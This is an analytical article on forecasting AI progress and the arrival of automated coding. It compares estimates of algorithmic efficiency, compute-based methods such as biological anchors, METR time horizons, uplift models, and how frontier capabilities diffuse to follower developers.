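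Catch-up is probably faster because a follower knows that the level can be reached and often roughly how the leader got there. The first model to reach a level may also have used more compute than it needed, as Grok 4 did. A follower can also distil a stronger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. This looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency only because the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. A leader can't gain this way because it has no stronger model to copy. Distillation isn't the whole explanation, though, as Ho notes that some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress.

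The estimates also differ in what they cover. The 2024 figure excludes post-training, while the later ones include some of its benefits, among them the switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved results on some benchmarks as much as using roughly 10 times the training compute would have. But these models save training compute partly by using more compute each time they are run. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of improvement of about 40 times a year. It did so in its reasoning mode, which used so many more tokens that the model cost more to run than the older one. Without post-training, the two models performed about equally well.

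Tuning to benchmarks inflates the figures further. Developers select data and training tasks that resemble popular tests, so a score of 50 may represent less general ability in 2025 than it did in 2023. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of the figures, because some of the improvement carries over to other work. No one has a good estimate of how much carries over.

### Better data or better algorithms

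Much of what analysts call algorithmic progress may be progress in data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) set off the recent debate by arguing this, and Ho largely accepts the argument. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, but their designs aren't different enough to make that believable. Meanwhile, developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text, and the leading ones spend billions of dollars on data.

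Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and switching recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years, far less than the 44-fold gain (12 × 3.7) expected if the two were independent. The two gains therefore overlap a good deal when measured in compute, even though Patel and Han found them nearly independent when measured in benchmark points.

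Patel and Han acknowledge that experiments on small models may overstate the role of data. Small models have little capacity, so poor text hurts their performance more, while a large model can absorb nearly everything. Patel and Han also say that better recipes mattered mainly because they kept very large training runs stable, an effect that an experiment at this scale can't detect.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed error on fixed data as fast as possible, points the other way. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, uses its records to estimate that methods alone improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2026. Including changes in data raises this to about 2.2. But he attributes much of the data effect to how developers used their text. OpenAI apparently trained GPT-2 on the same small collection about ten times,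 when a larger one would have worked better. He estimates that higher-quality text alone contributed a factor of 2 to 4 over the whole period.

Better data lowers the compute requirement just as better code does, but the distinction matters for extrapolation. Filtering the same web pages more cleverly has a limit, and if synthetic data can't replace fresh text, that part of the trend will slow. The distinction also matters for followers, who can use any published design but can't use a private collection of expert-written problems, except for what leaks out through distillation.

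### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) present the most serious challenge to the idea of a single yearly rate. They tried to find the individual inventions that add up to the 22,000-fold gain implied by the 2024 paper, but at small scale they couldn't.

They started with ablations, which remove one improvement at a time and measure how much more compute the model then needs. They tested activation functions, ways of encoding word order, normalisation, learning-rate schedules and optimisers on a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Most of these changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All the changes together, including the move to the Transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM, cut it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate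 gains. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenisation and mixture-of-experts designs raised the total to about 76, which left a gap of nearly 300-fold.

Next they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that the gap between them widens with compute. If the removable part of the error falls with compute C as C^(−p) for the old design and C^(−q) for the new one, with q larger than p, switching reduces the compute needed by a factor proportional to C^(1 − p/q). With equal exponents, the saving would be the same at every scale. If p/q is 0.75, a budget 10,000 times larger makes the saving ten times larger. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest error and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, gives a 352-fold saving.

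A second change also saves more compute at larger scales. Until 2022, developers followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice to spend most additional compute on larger models. Hoffmann's team showed that training data should grow as fast as model size. This correction makes little difference to small runs but reduces the compute needed at 2023 scale by a factor of 3.7. All the other changes in the reconstruction together contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplying all the gains gives a total of about 3,360 from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1 times a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

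The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline algorithm. If developers adopted the Transformer, invented nothing more and kept increasing compute, their algorithms would seem to improve every year when measured against an LSTM. Gundlach's team calculates that Transformers with mixture-of-experts gain 63% a year against an LSTM, but only a one-time factor of 2 against an ordinary Transformer. Some of the progress that forecasters attribute to researchers may therefore come from running existing algorithms on more chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that a cap on training compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

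Small developers gained far less. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same eleven years of inventions made training only about 20 times more efficient, or 1.3 times a year, which is slower than hardware improved. But 10¹⁶ FLOP is a very small amount of training. At the speeds chips achieve in practice, it takes a single H100 about 20 seconds, while the 2023 scale takes 300 of them about a day. Any company that competes with frontier developers trains far above the range where the Transformer's advantage fades. However, if the next such invention helps only above 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer limited to a hundredth of that can neither benefit from it nor easily discover it. It is also unsafe to assume that the compute needed for a capability will fall at a steady rate forever, because algorithmic gains shrink as the amount of compute does.

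The exact numbers are doubtful. The largest LSTM run used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 352-fold figure relies on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and almost no time on LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The main conclusion still holds if the difference between the exponents changes by 25% in either direction. The reconstruction falls short of the 22,000-fold total by a factor of 6.5. That factor understates the shortfall, because the 2024 paper's total covers 2014 to 2023 and the reconstruction starts in 2012.

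Gundlach's team also ran no experiments on data, excluded post-training and stopped at 2023. Ho objects that capabilities have lately improved without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than scale does. Forethought, by contrast, thinks the paper may understate its case. Gundlach's team assumed a constant 2-fold gain from mixture-of-experts, but other studies estimate a gain of 7 or even 20 times, rising with compute.

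### Which rate to use

For the frontier, a reasonable central estimate is a 4-fold improvement a year, with a range of 2 to 10. The controlled experiments and the historical reconstruction support a rate near the bottom of that range, but they leave out post-training, so the true rate is probably higher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools one estimate based on running costs and three based on training into about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed 4 in early 2025. Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, but the evidence for it comes largely from catch-up. If training compute stops growing, an estimate closer to 2 would be more reasonable. The rate could instead rise if AI does more of the research, and almost all of these data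 predate the current models.

For followers, a factor of 10 per year is a better central estimate, with a range of 3 to 50. That rate applies to benchmark scores in the first year or two after someone reaches a level, and to developers who can learn from the leader's outputs. Without that access, or for abilities that benchmarks measure badly, a factor of 3 to 10 per year is a safer estimate. Nobody has shown that a rate of 10 or more lasts for five years at the same level of capability, and most of the trend lines behind the high estimates cover less than two years.

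## Turning compute and capability trends into a date

Forecasters turn these trends into a date in two ways. Some estimate how much effective compute an event requires and project the year in which a developer will have that much. Others extrapolate a measure of AI capability, such as the length of the programming tasks it completes, until it reaches a level that should mean the event has happened. Both methods extend a trend drawn from data to a threshold that is mostly judgement, because nobody has seen the event yet.

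### Biological anchors

The best-known estimate of the effective compute required, R, is in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI is transformative AI). Cotra based the estimate on biology because the human brain is the only system known to have the abilities in question.

Her central estimate was that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and she assumed that a transformative model would need roughly ten times that to run. She then considered six ways to estimate the compute needed to train such a model with 2020 methods.

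| Anchor | What it is based on | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to adulthood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 10³³ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
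| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the human brain's estimated 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by 10⁹ seconds, or about thirty years of life, to get 10²⁴ FLOP. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied about 10²⁵ FLOP per second, for all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment, by the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since nervous systems first evolved.

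The three neural network anchors have most of the weight. Each multiplies the compute for one second of experience by the number of training examples and by the horizon, which is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether the model did well. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while one that runs a company might wait months. If the horizon is a thousand times longer, training takes a thousand times as much compute.

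Cotra spread each estimate over several orders of magnitude, combined them using the weights (with 10% reserved for the case that none applied), and compared the result with a projection of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. Her median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she now thought that automating AI research would be transformative enough and that training with short horizons might be sufficient.

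Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that the amount of computation the brain does is almost no guide to how much a machine built on other principles will need. Moravec had also reasoned from the brain when he predicted human-level AI by 2010. Even those who accept the approach have to choose among central estimates that span 17 orders of magnitude.

How much that uncertainty matters depends on how fast effective compute grows. Cotra expected growth of about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year after 2025, so a thousandfold error in R would move the date by seven or eight years. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve fourfold, effective compute grows 20-fold, or 1.3 orders of magnitude, and the same error moves the date by only 2.3 years. If methods have improved fourfold a year since 2020, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP were equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁹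 FLOP with 2020 methods, close to the short-horizon anchor. Effective compute would pass the medium-horizon anchor in early 2028 and the long-horizon anchor in 2030. Keeping Cotra's requirements and updating only her growth rates would therefore bring her original median forward by about two decades, provided that training compute kept growing fivefold a year.

### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach (Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the training compute needed from a scaling law instead of from the brain. The reasoning is that a model can probably do science if an expert judge can't tell its scientific papers from human ones.

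The scaling law says how far a model's predictions are from the best possible ones. This gap, L − E in the equation from Hoffmann and colleagues, is also roughly the evidence that each token gives an ideal judge who is trying to tell the model's text from a person's. The smaller the gap, the more text the judge needs. The steps are:

1. Choose how many tokens a human judge should have to read before reliably spotting the model. Epoch AI's 80% interval was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a midpoint of about 21,000. A typical scientific paper has about 5,600.
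2. Divide by a "slowdown factor", because people are worse at this than an ideal judge. The median guess was 53, which leaves about 400 tokens.
3. Find the gap at which an ideal judge would need that many tokens. If "reliably" means 90% confidence, the gap is about ln(9)/400, or 0.0055.
4. Use the scaling law to find the cheapest combination of parameters and data with that gap. With Epoch AI's central values it takes about 10³⁴ FLOP.

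Epoch AI treated the answer as a soft upper bound, because there may be ways to automate research that need less compute than imitating human text token by token. It therefore moved its estimates two-sevenths of the way toward 10²⁵ FLOP on a logarithmic scale, so an estimate of 10³⁴ became about 3 × 10³¹. It also lowered the probability it assigned to compute requirements that the largest models of 2023 had already met.

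The model then estimates when effective compute will exceed the requirement. Its default settings gave a median of 2029, with a 10th percentile of 2025 and a 90th of 2084. The probability was 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Epoch AI said these figures showed what extrapolation implies and weren't the researchers' overall view. In October 2023 it raised the model's assumed growth rates for spending and algorithms, and in January 2024 it stopped assuming that transformative AI would arrive by 2100.

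The compute requirement is hardly more certain than Cotra's. With Epoch AI's exponents, the gap shrinks so slowly as compute grows that requiring ten times as many tokens multiplies the compute needed by about 3 million. The 80% interval for the number of tokens alone therefore covers 13 orders of magnitude of compute, or more than 9 after the adjustment. Epoch AI polled its own staff to get both that interval and the slowdown factor, which it called perhaps the most subjective input of all.

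### METR's time horizon

The other family of methods uses trends in capability, so it doesn't require an estimate of how much compute is enough. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, at which the model succeeds in half of its attempts. It doesn't measure how long the model can run unattended, and when models complete a task, they usually do so several times faster than people.

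METR combined three sets of tasks to cover a wide range of difficulty. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the easiest set has 66 single-step tasks that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, while the hardest gives experts 8 hours. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score them.

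METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the model six times on every task, checks for cheating, and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is

P(success) = σ(b × log₂(h/t)),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, b says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. If b is 0.6, the model reaches 80% only on tasks a fifth as long.

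*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in 2023, GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview measured about 16 hours in May, and METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

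METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every 7 months. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the task collection, re-estimated 14 models, and found a doubling time of about 4.3 months since 2023. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth higher, at about tenfold a year, but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning will by then take up a sizable share of compute spending and can't keep growing faster than the total.

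The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In a March note, METR (2026) suggests that correcting for noise in the human times might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

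A steady doubling time doesn't mean steady progress in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth in time horizons in 2024 and 2025 may reflect models moving through that easier range.

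### From benchmark tasks to real work

Critics mostly object to what people infer from the horizon. Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar for work that has to be reliable. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and the human testers a small, unrepresentative group. METR says that its testers resemble new hires or freelancers with no knowledge of the project, and that an experienced employee would finish the same work sooner. So an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a day of an employee's job.

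Some companies now measure how well agents do the companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks needing two to four hours of human work in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to the midpoints of those two ranges gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over 2 hours in October. These horizons are far shorter than the benchmark figures, but the horizon doubled about every 5 months, not much slower than METR's trend.

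At 80% success, the same curves give a horizon of only about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. Two points are very little to extrapolate from, but the result fits Naam's complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work has grown far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. Agents seem to be getting better at tasks they used to fail without becoming much more reliable on tasks they mostly complete.

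*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, updates METR's capability measurements. The new set of tasks includes much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

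### How long a horizon does an Automated Coder need?

To get a date from the trend, a forecaster has to estimate what horizon an Automated Coder (AC) would have, and that estimate is uncertain. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon from 3 years to 1 year, at 80% success, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He and his co-author Lifland are both unsure what the right value is, and they wrote in their August post that it may be that no finite horizon is enough.

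If the 80% horizon was 3 hours in April 2026 and doubles every 4 months, it will reach a working year, or about 2,000 hours, after 9.4 doublings, in mid-2029. Setting the threshold at three working years instead moves the date about six months later, to the end of 2029.

The shape of the trend matters more. Many forecasters expect it to be superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the last. They argue that someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, whereas someone who can only work for a minute at a time lacks many skills. If every doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the one-year horizon arrives in May 2028, a year earlier, and the three-year horizon only two months after that. The horizon would become infinite after 40 months. The data so far aren't enough to tell whether the trend is superexponential, though METR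 found in 2025 that a plain exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a fixed date.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model combines both families. It projects effective compute, as Cotra did, but uses measured trends to estimate how much an AC needs. It also includes a feedback loop that the simpler methods leave out, in which better AI speeds up research, which raises effective compute and improves AI further.

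The model has three stages. In the first, AI gradually takes over coding, until it reaches AC. In the second, it takes over "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them, which leads to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The third covers the acceleration that follows. Human researchers, AI labour and computing power for experiments affect the rate of algorithmic progress. The forecasters give each uncertain input a distribution, run the model many times with values drawn from them, and calculate the share of runs in which AC has arrived by each date.

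The model set the AC requirement from time horizons alone until this August, when Lifland and colleagues added two alternatives, coding uplift and revenue, and gave the most weight to uplift. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Its value at AC is easier to estimate than the time horizon at AC, though present-day uplift is much harder to measure.

### The uplift calculation

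The authors also published a version simple enough to do by hand. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the quantity to extrapolate is uplift minus 1. If it doubles every T months, the wait is

months = T × log₂((U_AC − 1)/(U_now − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at AC. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. If the count starts in August 2026, AC arrives in May 2028.

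A simple model gives a reason to expect uplift minus 1 to grow exponentially for a while. If AI does a share f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, uplift is 1/(1 − f), and uplift minus 1 is f/(1 − f), the ratio of automated to remaining work. If that ratio grows exponentially, f follows an S-shaped curve, the usual pattern when a new technology replaces an old one. An uplift of 2 corresponds to automating half the work, and an uplift of 20 to automating 95%.

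The same arithmetic shows a weakness, which a reader raised in a comment on the August post. A company that still needs people for the last 5% can't dismiss them, however fast they work. The full model deals with this by letting the curve for automated coding tasks pass 100%, so that AI eventually does every task. The simple version assumes that this happens at around 20.

The next table changes one input at a time.

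| Input changed | New value | Months from August 2026 | Arrival of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now | 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift now | 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now | 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time | 7 months | 30 | February 2029 |
| Uplift at AC | 10 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Uplift at AC | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

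An error in the doubling time, T, moves the date more than an equal percentage error in any other input, because the wait is proportional to T. Doubling T adds 21 months, while raising the required uplift from 20 to 40 adds only 5. But forecasters disagree far more about present uplift. Values from 1.04 to 4 all have some evidence behind them, and that range moves the date by two and a half years. The uplift needed for AC is the only threshold in the calculation, and it affects the date least.

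The low values come from a METR study that measured a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this range was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The high value is the average from an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 lies between them, and he also relied on a private estimate of 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole.

Anthropic's surveys are also the main evidence for the doubling time. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every 2 months. The authors lengthened that to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model in the second survey, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months in deference to colleagues who thought progress felt slower.

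If employees overstate uplift minus 1 by the same factor each time, the doubling time is unaffected. But the two surveys aren't alike, because the first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. Small errors in the first figure also change the doubling time a lot. If that figure had been 1.5, the uncorrected doubling time would have been 2.7 months. Two surveys at one company are weak evidence for the input to which the date is most sensitive.

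Self-reported productivity gains can change the forecast date substantially. In a newer survey, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Using 12 as the formula's November value, with the other inputs unchanged, gives AC in March 2027. But the figure covers all their work, not just coding, and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken them otherwise, so it would be unwise to use it without a large discount.

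### Revenue, and why the methods agree

The revenue method assumes that customers pay more for more capable AI. AI Futures Project relates the leading developer's annualized revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, and the best models have lately gained about 15 points a year. The forecasters then guess what a company's revenue would be when it first has an AC. The discussion under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mentions one guide, the combined income of all software engineers.

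Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. Partly for that reason, revenue growth is forecast to slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold. At those slower rates, a tenfold error in the revenue threshold moves the date by 14 to 17 months.

The methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates for AC, which surprised the authors and made them somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than if three separate teams had found it, because the same people chose the inputs to all three methods. They admit that they may have leaned toward their existing views without noticing, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple model before he set his own uplift inputs. All three methods also extrapolate from the same short period of very fast growth, so a slowdown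 would make all three wrong.

The forecasters adjust the model's output. Brendan Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030, which he cut to 60% to allow for mistakes and omissions. Lifland moved his forecast later for the same reason, and because the model assumes that training data will improve in step with algorithms. After these adjustments, the August medians for AC were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Their 90th percentiles were much further apart, at April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070 respectively. In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier after METR estimated Anthropic's current rate of progress.

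The table lists what each method relies on. Each method needs at least one number that nobody can measure yet, listed in the last column.

| Method | Compute | Algorithms | Benchmarks | Staff surveys | Revenue | Main guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Which anchor applies |
| Direct Approach | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | How much text a judge should need |
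| Time horizon trend alone | No | No | Yes | No | No | Horizon at AC, and whether the trend bends |
| Simple uplift model | No | No | No | Yes | No | True uplift today, and uplift at AC |
| AI Futures Model, time horizon version | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Horizon at AC |
| AI Futures Model, uplift version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | True uplift today, and how fast it is growing |
| AI Futures Model, revenue version | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Revenue at AC |

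## Estimating when other developers can train the same capability

Once a frontier developer has reached a capability, another developer can match it as soon as it can afford the training run and knows how to carry it out. The growth rates for chips and methods give a first estimate of when the run becomes affordable. The time needed to learn how to carry it out is harder to calculate, and the most detailed evidence comes from the two years after OpenAI published its language model GPT-3.

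### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model what a budget buys in two steps. Hardware price-performance, f_h, turns i dollars into b = f_h(i) operations. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, turns those operations into a model with performance p = f_a(b). Together,

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Performance means a directly measurable quantity, such as a language model's error in predicting text. A capability, such as solving coding problems, appears when performance passes some level, sometimes abruptly. Over time, the same money buys more computing operations, and training with the same number of operations produces a better model.

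The paper leaves the shape of the curves open. To get numbers, suppose that the FLOP a dollar buys grows by a factor h each year and that algorithmic progress adds a factor r. After t years, a budget of i dollars buys effective compute of

E(t) = i × k × (h × r)^t,

where k is what a dollar buys at the start. For a fixed capability, E is constant, so the cost i falls by a factor of h × r each year. This is the access effect, and it lets more and more developers reach the capability. For a fixed budget, E grows by that same factor each year. This is the performance effect, which lets the leaders use the same gains to reach capabilities that nobody had before. A follower with budget i_F can afford what a leader did with budget i_L after

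t = ln(i_L / i_F) / ln(h × r) years.

Suppose three developers spend $100 million, $10 million and $1 million on each run. Let h be 1.49 and r be 10, the central estimates given earlier for chips and for catch-up progress. The cost of training a given capability then falls 14.9-fold a year. The second developer can afford to match the first one's model after 10 months, and the third can after 20. By then, another $100 million buys the leader 100 times its original effective compute, so the smaller developers can eventually match each of the leader's models, but its lead doesn't shrink.

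That result depends on three assumptions, which Pilz and colleagues later relax: budgets stay constant, every developer gets every improvement, and nobody can use a model that someone else trained.

Training budgets have grown. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, by the estimate that Pilz and colleagues use, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023. If the leader's spending grows 3.5-fold a year while a follower's doubles, a tenfold gap in budgets becomes a 17.5-fold gap a year later. The follower's budget growth, which multiplies h × r in the formula, helps it catch up faster, but its lag still lengthens from about 8 months to 10.

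Using one value of r for both effects is also too simple, because the performance effect depends on frontier progress, not catch-up progress. With a frontier rate of 4, the leader in the example would have 21 times its original effective compute after 20 months, not 100 times. If its budget also grew 3.5-fold a year, it would have about 180 times. In this example, then, the lead grows largely because of spending, and it would shrink if spending stopped growing.

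A leading developer can also reach a point where better performance is no longer useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a developer that reaches that level now has effectively caught up. In other fields, such as automated trading, a small lead is valuable because a slightly better model can earn most of the profit.

### How fast the cost falls

If a training run costs $100 million and only algorithms improve, the cost of matching it falls to $1 million after ln(100)/ln(r) years. The last column of the table also assumes that chips improve by a factor of 1.49 a year.

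| Algorithmic progress per year (r) | Years to $1 million, algorithms only | Years with cheaper chips too |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Cheaper chips save more than a year at the slowest rate and about a month at the fastest. In every row, a tenfold fall in cost takes half as long as the hundredfold fall.

Older records of actual costs fit the slow end of the table. According to Pilz and colleagues, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. Two years after GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of 3.2-fold a year. Both rates include the effect of better hardware. They predate reasoning models, so they don't rule out a faster fall today.

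In practice, training costs fall less steadily than in the formula. Algorithmic gains tend to arrive as separate inventions, as Pilz and colleagues point out in the paper's 2025 version, and chip prices can rise for a while. Chip rental prices rose about 30% this year by May, so for a follower renting its chips, a threefold gain from better methods would have reduced the cost only 2.3-fold.

### How GPT-3 spread

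Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier researched in 2022, is the most detailed history of developers catching up with a leading model. OpenAI published GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Cottier studied GPT-3, six other models that he classed as "GPT-3-like", and two that fell short. To be GPT-3-like, a model had to predict text, use its whole network for every token, and have at least 10²³ FLOP of training compute, about a third of GPT-3's. Cottier spent roughly 500 hours on the project, much of it estimating costs and team sizes from public sources, and consulted about 30 experts.

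DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, 7 months after GPT-3. The first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 came after 23 months, when Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022. OPT-175B was also the first model of similar quality whose weights outsiders could get, although they had to be researchers and apply for access.

| Estimate (90% interval) | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
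| Compute cost including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

(Cottier's figure for GPT-3's final run is well above the $4.6 million in Pilz's paper, which was a minimum.) The second row matters for anyone using the cost formula, because a follower has to pay for its mistakes as well as its final run. But it is a rough guess, based on Cottier's assumption that a whole project takes about three times the compute of the final run. He drew that assumption from his intuition and one expert's opinion.

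Both lags need some correction. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 but didn't publish it until December 2021, so publication dates alone would have given outsiders a lag of 19 months. The 23-month lag is probably too short. OPT-175B scored about 2% worse than GPT-3 on 14 benchmarks, which just met the threshold for a replication. Cottier later said he probably wouldn't count it as a success if he were starting again. In November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3, he was 90% confident that nobody could simply download a model that was uncontroversially better.

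The sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run came mostly from hardware. Meta used Nvidia's A100 chips, which could be up to six times as efficient for this work as the V100s that OpenAI had used, and seems to have kept them busier. Meta made little use of better algorithms. Hoffmann and colleagues' finding about the balance between model size and data would have cut the compute by a further factor of 3, but it was published in March 2022, too late for OPT-175B. Together, the two savings amount to about a 21-fold fall in cost by the end of 2022, or 3.4-fold a year.

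### What held the followers back

Cottier ranks compute as the main obstacle and expertise as the second. He estimates that compute for a typical project costs 16 times as much as salaries (90% interval of 3 to 81) and 31 times as much as collecting GPT-3's raw text. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 on chips that the cloud company CoreWeave provided for free, but it couldn't get enough of them and trained a 20-billion-parameter model instead.

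Expertise was a bigger obstacle than salaries suggest, because few people had trained models this large. Cottier thought a team needed at least two years of such experience between its members. A larger compute budget could make up for some inexperience. He estimated that only the best three to seven labs could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022 with a total compute budget of $2 million. With $10 million, four people with two years' experience between them might have managed it, because they could afford more failed or inefficient runs.

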